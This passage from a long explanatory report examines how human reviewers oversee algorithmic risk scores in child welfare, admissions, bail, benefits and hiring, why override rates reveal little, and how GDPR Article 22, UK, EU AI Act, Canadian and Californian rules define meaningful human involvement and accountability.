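For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores that screeners saw. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the mistake as a natural experiment, because they could compare the displayed score with the one the model should have produced. Lee and colleagues report that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

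Screeners may catch a miscalculation more easily than a bias. If the software leaves out half of a family's record, the score will conflict with what the screener can read in that record. But a model trained on data from decades of heavier surveillance of poor families will give a score that agrees with the record, because the same surveillance produced both.

In a 2022 study of race in the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Lee and colleagues report that the screeners' judgement narrowed the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children from 20% to 9%.

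That is a large change, and critics of human discretion would have predicted the opposite. But it doesn't show that the screeners made better decisions about particular children. Suppose the algorithm recommends investigating 60 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 white families, and screeners cut the first number to 52 and raise the second to 43. The gap falls from 20 points to 9, whether or not any children in the eight Black families no longer investigated were in danger. Both findings also come from one county and one tool, so they are not independent evidence about how child-welfare offices generally behave.

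Advisers at Georgia State University used a model to help identify students who might need attention. Kara Schechtman and colleagues (2025), as reported by Lee and colleagues, estimated that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the model did not have. Advisers have to use such information to correct the model, but they could also use it badly.

### An admissions office that the score barely moved

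It would be unethical to give some university applicants a deliberately bad score to see whether admissions officers noticed. Lee and colleagues instead used predictive multiplicity, which is when similarly accurate models give the same person different scores. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective American university, they randomly chose which of their two similarly accurate models supplied the score that officers saw. Neither score was known to be worse, but the two scores differed for 14,305 applicants.

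The effect they wanted to measure, which they call algorithmic sensitivity, is:

AS = average of [Y(higher score shown) − Y(lower score shown)]

Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Each applicant has only one real outcome, so nobody can calculate the difference for one person. But because the score shown was chosen at random, the researchers could compare admission rates between applicants whose higher score was shown and those whose lower score was shown. An AS of zero would mean that the choice of score made no difference on average. Calculating it doesn't require knowing who ought to have been admitted.

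Officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The effect also switched between positive and negative as the gap between the two scores widened, whereas it should have grown if officers were following the score. It was close to zero among applicants whom at least one model placed in the top 20%.

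Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter, and the measured effect of 0.42 points would improve them by about a tenth. The study rules out officers mechanically following the score, but the score could still influence decisions enough to matter to a borderline applicant.

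The experiment also can't show why the effect was so small. Officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant, in which case a much larger error might still have swayed them. The two models' scores differed by only about 1.5 deciles on average. Every application had a score, so the experiment didn't measure what officers would have done without one.

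Officers may have learned little new from the score, since both models were trained to predict the university's own past admissions decisions. Officers also had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which the models lacked. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, with no recommendation or cut-off attached. An officer who never looks at the score avoids being misled by it but also has no chance to correct it. Lee and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that the officers were exercising the oversight that policies assume.

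### Reviewers who add bias

Kentucky changed its bail law so that a defendant's risk score set a recommended default, which judges could override. Lee and colleagues report that, in a 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright, judges overrode the default in favour of harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. This made the racial gap in pretrial detention wider than the default alone would have. If the overrides had mainly corrected the score's mistakes, they should have fallen similarly on Black and white defendants with similar cases.

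"Comparable" here means similar in recorded facts. Judges could have responded to something in court that was not in the data, such as a threat to a witness. But such facts would explain the gap only if they occurred more often among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same records, and if judges weighed them correctly.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a more mixed pattern in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003. Judges did use the score, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

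These departures need different explanations. Young people reoffend more often, so risk scores tend to rate them as high risk, while many judges see youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may accept the prediction but think a long sentence would be unjust, which the score is not designed to assess. Longer sentences for Black defendants have no such justification, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that they may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

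The results from both states fit selective adherence, because judges gave less weight to lenient advice when the defendant was Black. We can't tell from the records what the judges were thinking, so it is only an inference that they relied on a stereotype. Still, the pattern matters for reading the wider research on courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign of judges relying too heavily on scores, and that this should calm fears of automation bias. But their conclusion is about average influence, which can be modest because judges accept a score for some defendants and dismiss it for others.

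### Which conditions make review work?

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a philosophical account of oversight by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four requirements: they have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, are in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and intend to do the job properly. Participants in the hiring experiment could reject every recommendation, but they couldn't see from one shortlist that the tool was biased. Kentucky judges had power and a great deal of information. If prejudice caused their overrides, they failed the fourth requirement, and redesigning the screen wouldn't fix that.

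Faas and colleagues asked twelve people with relevant expertise, in four workshops, to check an AI system's marking of student answers, though they did not test these requirements. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or on the system's typical mistakes, but to do this they had to understand its weaknesses.

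Researchers have suggested several more specific conditions. The table separates those that researchers have varied in an experiment from those inferred by comparing studies that differ in many ways.

| Condition | Evidence | Has anyone tested it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Hiring experience made no difference online; professionals corrected scores in Allegheny County and widened a racial gap in Kentucky | No; people brought their own experience |
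| Time per case | People rely more on the machine when hurried | Yes, in laboratories, but not in these field studies |
| Information the model lacks | Advisers and call screeners appear to use it well; some judges use it badly | Yes, for radiologists' accuracy, but not for these officials |
| Cost of overriding | Screeners overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval | No; nobody removed the requirement for comparison |
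| Feedback | Prompt feedback seems to help people predict, but seeing a model's errors can make them distrust it | Partly; not for officials' overrides |
| Having to answer for the decision | It reduces automation bias | Yes, but not in these field studies |

Agencies cite expertise more readily than any other condition, and the evidence for it is weak. Amateurs in the hiring experiment followed the tool and professionals in the admissions office barely reacted, but the two studies also differ in almost everything else. The amateurs had only the résumés to go on, with under a minute for each. They saw an explicit recommendation, which the researchers could reverse completely, while the professionals saw a number that moved by a tenth or two. Professionals given the hiring task might have behaved much as the amateurs did.

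The case for more time is stronger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance, and other laboratory studies found that people in a hurry stay closer to the score they first see. No one has shown how much the decisions in Kentucky or Virginia would have changed with more time, and a judge with a fixed prejudice might use the time to justify the same decision better.

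The most important condition is probably that the reviewer has information the model lacks, because a reviewer who has only the model's inputs can catch an error only by reasoning better from them. In the experiment with radiologists, background information about the patient made them more accurate, whereas the algorithm's predictions did not on average. But having extra information doesn't make a reviewer likely to correct the model's errors. The Virginia judges also knew things that the score didn't include, and some of what they did with that knowledge was unfair.

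Requiring approval for an override might make reviewers think harder before they depart from the score, or it might lead them to accept recommendations they doubt because asking a supervisor takes time. In Allegheny County, screeners needed approval and still overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. Nobody knows how many more wrong scores they would have overridden without the requirement.

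Feedback can also help or mislead. A caseworker who learns whether the claimants he paid were in fact entitled can find out which of his hunches are reliable. But if he hears only about the model's failures, because people complain about wrongful refusals and nobody reports correct ones, he may come to distrust a model that usually does better than he does.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that social accountability, or having to answer to others for one's decisions, has reduced automation bias, and suggest that this matters for elected judges. The effect may depend on whom the decision-maker answers to. A supervisor who reads the reasons for a decision rewards careful thought, but voters mostly hear about released defendants who commit serious crimes, which gives judges an incentive to detain.

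Another common proposal is to explain the model's output. In the research that Wilson and colleagues review, explanations sometimes reduce overreliance, depending on their type, and are more valuable when the task is hard. In Dana's case, the explanation "most of this score comes from a second wage" would point her caseworker to the relevant line of the letter, while "high-risk financial profile" would give him another reason to click "accept".

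### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies often measure human review by how often staff override the model, since the software records this automatically. In an invented example, three offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same model, which is wrong in 150 cases in each office. Staff in each office override 100 recommendations. Each override fixes an error if the model was wrong and creates one otherwise.

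| Office | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 of 150 | 10 of 850 | 10% | 70 |
| East | 15 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 10% | 220 |
| South | 5 of 150 | 95 of 850 | 10% | 240 |

Reviewers in the North office catch most of the mistakes. In the East office they might as well choose their overrides by lottery. Those in the South office behave like Sele and Chugunova's monitors and intervene least where they should intervene most. The override rate is the same in all three because it combines two different quantities:

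override rate = *a* × *e* + *b* × (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers override, and *b* is the share of right ones they override. Good review means a high *a* and a low *b*. In the North office *a* is 60% and *b* is about 1%, while in the East office both are 10%. An agency that knows only the override rate can't work out *a* or *b*.

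A low override rate may therefore mean that staff approve everything, that the model is rarely wrong, or that staff read each file and would have reached the same answer without the model. In Dane County, judges matched the score's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because the quickest way to meet it is to override at random.

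Equal override rates for different groups can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the model recommends paying 400 of 500 claimants in each of two groups, and caseworkers override 50 recommendations in each. In one group they turn 40 refusals into payments and 10 payments into refusals. In the other they do the reverse. The first group ends with 430 people paid (86%) and the second with 370 (74%). The override rate is 10% in both groups, but the caseworkers have created a gap of 12 percentage points that the model did not recommend. The agency can detect this gap only if it records the direction of each override along with the claimant's group.

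Estimating *a* and *b* takes more work. The city could add closed cases with known answers to the caseworkers' queue, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and count how many the caseworkers catch. No claimant would suffer if a caseworker missed one. The planted errors should include plausible ones, such as counting a wage that ended in March, because an absurd score would be too easy to spot. Caseworkers may still check more carefully if they suspect a test, and the method works only where the city knows the right answer.

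Some disagreement with a model never appears as an override. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed staff in a large police department and a criminal court, and Lee and colleagues report that algorithmic tools there tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the work. A caseworker who distrusts the wage register can correct Dana's income before he runs the model. Her score falls, the model recommends payment, and he accepts. Another caseworker could raise the income entered for someone he dislikes. The log would record both decisions as agreement with the model.

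## When does the law count a decision as made by a human?

Many legal duties apply to a decision only if no person took a real part in it. If Dana's caseworker reads her employer's letter and still refuses her, the refusal is an ordinary official decision. If he clicks "accept" without opening the file, data protection law in much of Europe treats the refusal as automated, even though his name is on it. The city may then need a special legal basis for the refusal, and it must give Dana extra information and a chance to have a person look at her case. The test, called meaningful human involvement, is whether a person took a real part in the decision or only approved it as a formality.

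### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on fully automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone. The best-known modern version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

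An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Dana has no contract with her city, so in an EU country the city would in practice need a law that allowed automatic refusals. If a caseworker really judges each claim, Article 22 doesn't apply and the city doesn't need that law.

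In joint guidelines in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision is not "solely" automated if a person with the authority and competence to change it considers all the relevant data and does more than make a token gesture. Under a literal reading of "solely", an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee click once to approve the decision. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so the city would break it by refusing Dana automatically even if she never complained.

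### When the score is the decision

A lender often makes the final decision on a loan but buys the credit score from another company. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, assessed her negatively. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The German court that heard her case found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low enough.

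On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in loan applicants' legal protection, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and the credit bureau that could explain it would not have made a decision.

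The ruling extended Article 22 to companies that only produce scores. It also made human approval at the bank less important. In a letter published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), the government interprets the judgment as applying Article 22 even when a human makes the final decision, if that decision depends mainly on the score.

The court set no percentage for "strongly". Agreement alone doesn't show whether a person relied on a score, because people often agree with a score they haven't seen, as the judges in Dane County did. A bank officer who refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score or reacting to the same unpaid debts that lowered it. The bank could show which if it had a record of what the officer thought before seeing the score.

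The judgment worried Dutch public agencies, which use risk scores to choose whose tax return or benefit claim to check. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that an agency can select cases this way without a special law, provided it has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person meaningfully assesses the case. The government specified in its response, also published by the Eerste Kamer, that any consequences for the person must come only after the human assessment. Dana's city could therefore use her score of 0.64 to send her claim to a caseworker. But if it stopped her payments while the claim waited in his queue, the score would have harmed her before anyone had assessed her claim.

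### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud were automated, because the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge, and that nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

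In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court reached the same conclusion about fraud scores, earnings profiles and deductions from drivers' pay for trips that the software classified as invalid. Even a deduction of a few euros directly changes what a driver earns.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. A spokesperson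 told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive, but it does little to clarify how much human review makes a decision count as human, because the regulator found that no one had reviewed the suspensions. The 2023 ruling is the better guide for an employer whose staff look at each case briefly.

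### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The word "solely" would stay, so the test for token review would not change, but a company could more easily admit that nobody reviewed a case and still act lawfully.

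The proposal had not become law by early November 2026. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article from that month by the law firm Mills & Reeve, still describes the original right and its three exceptions as the EU rule.

### The UK's new articles

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make such decisions in most situations, as long as they tell people about them and let people comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. If Dana's city were in the UK, it could refuse her automatically because of her wages, but a score that used a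 claimant's disability would need a stronger justification.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, but these rules cover only decisions that harm the person. They also differ in letting the police withhold these safeguards, for example to avoid damaging an investigation, if someone meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This human review replaces the suspect's own chance to object. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that a particular kind of review does or doesn't count as meaningful, and Article 22D gives them the same power over ordinary decisions.

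The details come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which was then the UK's data protection regulator. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of that draft, lists what a human should do or have for involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
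- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A decision counts as made by a human only if a person takes a real part in that particular decision. If a manager checks one case in twenty, the other nineteen remain automated. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as taking part. The organisation should keep a record of what the human did.

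By this standard, the review-on-request arrangement described earlier is automated decision-making, because the caseworker sees the file only after the refusal takes effect. Under deferral, only decisions on the claims that the system sends to caseworkers can count as human.

The ICO says that software doesn't make a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The draft doesn't say how simple the rule must be, and this gap could be large. *Key findings*, from an ICO report on recruitment, applies the same reasoning to the yes-or-no questions that employers use to screen out applicants without the right to work in the UK, which makes sense. But Robodebt also applied a fixed rule, dividing a year's earnings by 26, and the results seriously affected people. A regulator could reply that calculating a debt involves evaluating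 someone's earnings, which a yes-or-no question does not. The ICO lists working out tax owed among decisions with a legal effect, which supports that reply but doesn't settle which rules are simple enough to fall outside the law.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due that summer. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September, and its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November. A formal code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect before 2027. The earlier guidance remains available until the new version is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

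### What the regulator found in recruitment

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions. Hiring managers saw each candidate's score and chose who would go to the next stage, so a person nominally decided every case.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose screen marks candidates red, amber or green. She has been trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers. In practice, she reviews the green candidates carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she made a human decision about the green candidates but rubber-stamped the rejections of the red ones, which therefore count as automated.

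The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that many employers will choose the safeguards, because reviewing everyone will often be impractical with large numbers of applications.

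The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO didn't study outcomes, so its findings are better evidence of how token review happens than of how common it is. They also cast doubt on official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the employers in the recruitment study would probably also have told the survey that people made their decisions.

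### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an official's sign-off doesn't stop a system from being "high-risk", the category subject to the Act's strictest ordinary duties. This category includes many of the systems used to assess benefit claims, creditworthiness, job applicants and students. A system that profiles people, like the one that produces Dana's score, can't use the Act's exemption for tools that do only minor or preparatory work.

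Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company that built the model for Dana's city would have to give caseworkers a usable way to reject a score, and the city would have to employ caseworkers who knew when to use it.

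Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires a person to approve each decision. A system that meets Article 14 can still refuse claims automatically, in which case Article 22 applies as well. A caseworker may also review a claim closely enough to satisfy Article 22 even though the supplier has not documented the model's weaknesses as the AI Act requires.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that the Act provides only part of what fair oversight needs. They criticise how it splits duties between providers and deployers, and note that it has no rules on oversight at the level of the whole organisation or on how long oversight must last. They also warn that explanations meant to help overseers can make them rely too much on the system.

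These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that a separate set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 is the main EU-wide rule on the human's role in a decision like Dana's.

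### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in decisions that could do more harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels, ranging from Level I, where a decision's effects are at most minor, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

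An official therefore can't exempt a system from the directive by approving its output. Other duties, such as assessing the system's impact, still apply. But the directive doesn't settle how much an official must do to make the "final decision" at the top two levels, and clicking "accept" seems to satisfy its wording.

California's privacy regulations come closer to Article 22. From 1 January 2027, businesses must meet the regulations' duties on automated decisions when they use technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company whose staff meet all three conditions has no duties under this part of the rules. In September 2026, California passed a separate law on the use of automated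 systems in dismissals.

Colorado's statute, whose main duties begin on the same day, takes the opposite approach. Those duties depend on whether a tool materially influenced the decision, so they can still apply to a refusal that a loan officer carefully considered.

### The tests compared

The table leaves out Colorado because its duties don't depend on a person having been absent.

| Rule | When the person must act | Authority to change the outcome | Competence | Information the person must consider |
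|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as EU regulators read it | Before the decision affects the person | Required | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data |
| UK draft guidance | Before the organisation applies the decision, in every case | Required, with real discretion | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use, but not necessarily in each case | Able to disregard or reverse the output | Competence, training and support | Enough to interpret the output |
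| Canada, two higher levels | Before the final decision | The person makes the final decision | Training, with more at higher levels | No fixed list |
| California | Before the final decision | Required | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information |

Under the main European and Californian tests, a reviewer without the power to change the result doesn't count. The tests differ most on what the reviewer must look at. The Dutch regulator's final guidance goes further than most. It requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In Dana's case, that would include the letter.

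### A clerk with 200 files a day

Suppose a clerk in Dana's city approves 200 recommendations in a seven-hour workday, which gives her about two minutes for each. None of these rules sets a minimum time, and the two-minute average alone doesn't determine whether the law counts the decisions as made by a human.

With a threshold of 0.60, the model in the earlier example recommends refusing 11.5% of claims, or 23 of her 200. If she spends one minute on each of the 177 recommended payments, she has just over ten minutes for each refusal, which is enough to open Dana's file, read a one-page letter and check it against the wage register. Her refusals could pass every test in the table if she has the authority and training to depart from the score. Some of the payments she approves in one minute might count as automated, since approving a benefit also has a legal effect, but few claimants would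 complain.

Now suppose she gives each of the 23 refusals ten seconds, like the manager in the recruitment study. She still meets the requirements of timing and authority, but she hasn't considered the information, including Dana's letter in the file, so the refusals are automated under the GDPR, the UK draft and California's rules. Under Canada's directive, she has arguably made the final decision. Under the AI Act, the question would be whether the city gave her the training and support that oversight requires, and a workload that leaves no time to read would count against the city.

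Her acceptance rate adds some evidence. About 39% of the model's refusals at this threshold are wrong, so roughly nine of the 23 people refused each day are entitled to the allowance. If she accepts every refusal for a month, she has missed all of these mistakes. The files may contain nothing that would reveal them, but more likely, she isn't reading the files.

The ICO took a similar view before the law changed. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) explains that the ICO said decisions may count as automated if reviewers both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO also said reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. The clerk has no real authority to override it if her manager counts overrides as errors.

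Under SCHUFA, if the city bought its scores from an outside company and the clerk followed them in nearly every case, that company might itself be making automated decisions about Dana, even though its staff had never heard of her.

### Does the line reward token review?

Involving a person in a decision removes legal duties, and from outside, a token review looks much like a real one. The ICO gives an example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The comparison below adds invented assumptions: a real review takes five minutes, a token one takes ten seconds, and 3% of the 9,900 rejected applicants would ask for a person to reconsider, with each reconsideration taking 20 minutes.

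| What the company does | Staff time | What rejected applicants get |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every application properly | 833 hours | A human decision |
| Clicks through the software's rejections and calls them human decisions | 28 hours | An automated decision without the safeguards |
| Admits that the decisions are automated and reviews them on request | 99 hours | An automated decision with the safeguards |

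Token review takes the fewest hours, as long as no one finds out. Under the EU rule, a company that can't use any of the three exceptions can't lawfully choose the third row, so token review saves it about 805 hours. In the UK, where the third row is usually lawful, token review saves about 71 hours. The British reform therefore weakens the incentive to fake human review, but it does so by allowing many more decisions to be made without a person.

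Regulators treat a decision with only token human review as automated, so an organisation that relies on such a review and omits the required safeguards breaks the rules. The ICO found that employers had not put these safeguards in place because they didn't think they were making automated decisions, although many already had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection. The ICO also asks for a record of the human part in every decision, which makes it harder to claim a review that never happened.

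The answer is right about the law but depends on enforcement, and the ICO's recruitment report named no employers. The requested record could also become a formality, since a clerk who spends ten seconds on a file can still choose "I have considered all relevant information" from a menu. Time stamps, a log of the documents she opened, and planted errors would make a review harder to fake.

A genuine review can meet the legal tests without protecting anyone. Participants in the hiring experiment read the résumés, had full authority and chose before anything took effect, yet their choices reproduced the tool's racial bias. They had no training in the tool's weaknesses, so they would not meet that part of the UK draft, but training can't help with a bias that the employer hasn't discovered.

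Some rules, like those in Colorado and Canada, depend on how much a tool influences a decision or how serious the decision is. Organisations have less to gain from a token reviewer under these rules, because involving a person doesn't remove their other duties. But the rules also place duties on organisations whose staff do read every file. They make Dana's protection depend less on whether the caseworker spent ten minutes on her file or ten seconds. Her refusal letter will look the same either way, and under Article 22 she would usually have to rely on the city's own records to find out.

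## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Suppose Dana finally proves that she left her second job in March. The decision to refuse her was wrong, and at least four parties helped produce it. A vendor built a model that can't use letters. The city bought the model and connected it to a wage register that is slow to drop old jobs. A manager set the threshold at 0.60 and gave the caseworker forty files to close by evening, and the caseworker clicked "accept".

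Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes this idea from Mark Bovens. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or regulator, professional peers, or the public. Different forums need different explanations. A court might ask whether the city had the legal power to refuse Dana, while an auditor might ask how many other claimants had the same fault in their records.

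Each part can fail separately. An ombudsman may get a full explanation from the city but have no power to make it pay. A minister may resign before anyone establishes what went wrong. The vendor may understand the model but owe Dana no explanation, because its contract is with the city. Cobbe and her co-authors mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and intellectual property law protected it.

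### What each party has to explain

Under every arrangement, the vendor should be able to explain how the model turns data into a score and how often it is wrong. The city should be able to explain why it relied on that register. What the manager and the reviewer have to explain depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | The manager | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides alone | Why refusals start at 0.60, and why nobody checks them | There is no reviewer |
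| The system decides and a person reviews on request | Why refusals take effect before anyone reads the file | What he did after Dana objected |
| The model recommends and a person decides | How much time and information he gave the reviewer | Why he accepted the score despite the letter |
| The model decides easy cases and passes on the rest | How the city separates easy cases from hard ones | Only the cases he received |
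| The person judges first and then sees the model's view | What happens when the two disagree | His first judgement and any change to it |

It is unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for missing goals that nobody explained to him. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine an official who can predict perfectly which jobseekers will find work. If the minister also wants to encourage particular groups to gain qualifications but never says so, the official may still send the wrong people on courses. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but the two have different aims or information.

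### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Everyone involved in refusing Dana's claim has an excuse that may be true. The staff who run the register never see a housing claim. The vendor warned the city that the scores depend on accurate wage data. The manager expected caseworkers to catch mistakes, but the caseworker had only a few minutes and couldn't check the number he was given. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

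In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the plant had sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators misread the situation, and many accounts blamed them. These cases show how blame can move towards the operator, though a few well-known accidents can't show how often it does.

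Dana's caseworker is in a similar position. His name is on the refusal, so he is the easiest person to find. If the city disciplines him and changes nothing else, the next caseworker will get the same score from the same register, with the same forty files to close. But he isn't blameless just because others were also at fault, and if he had ten minutes and never opened the letter, he should answer for that.

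### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control of automated systems. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, but the conditions also fit decisions about individuals.

The first condition, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. "System" here includes the people and the organisation as well as the software. The reason for paying Dana is that she earns too little to afford her rent, so a system under meaningful control would change its answer when her second wage stopped. Automatic refusal fails this condition in her case, but a caseworker who reads the letter can meet it.

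The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who designed or operated the system, understood what it could do, and recognised that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A caseworker who has never heard of the delay in the register does not meet this condition, but the manager would if she knew about the delay and set the threshold anyway.

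This differs from the legal test of meaningful human involvement, which generally concerns a person's part in each decision. A well-designed automatic system could meet both of the philosophers' conditions without anyone reading individual files. Conversely, a careful caseworker could satisfy the legal test even if no one in the office understands the model.

Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on which reasons count. If a government wants to recover as much money as possible, a system that ruins families over small mistakes tracks that aim very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, which would rule out such a system, but their conditions don't specify who decides what is fair when officials, ministers and claimants disagree.

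### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials and a model made decisions together, and both failed. The tax administration paid parents an allowance in advance and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. Between 2013 and 2019, it gave each new application a risk score using a model trained on past applications. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand.

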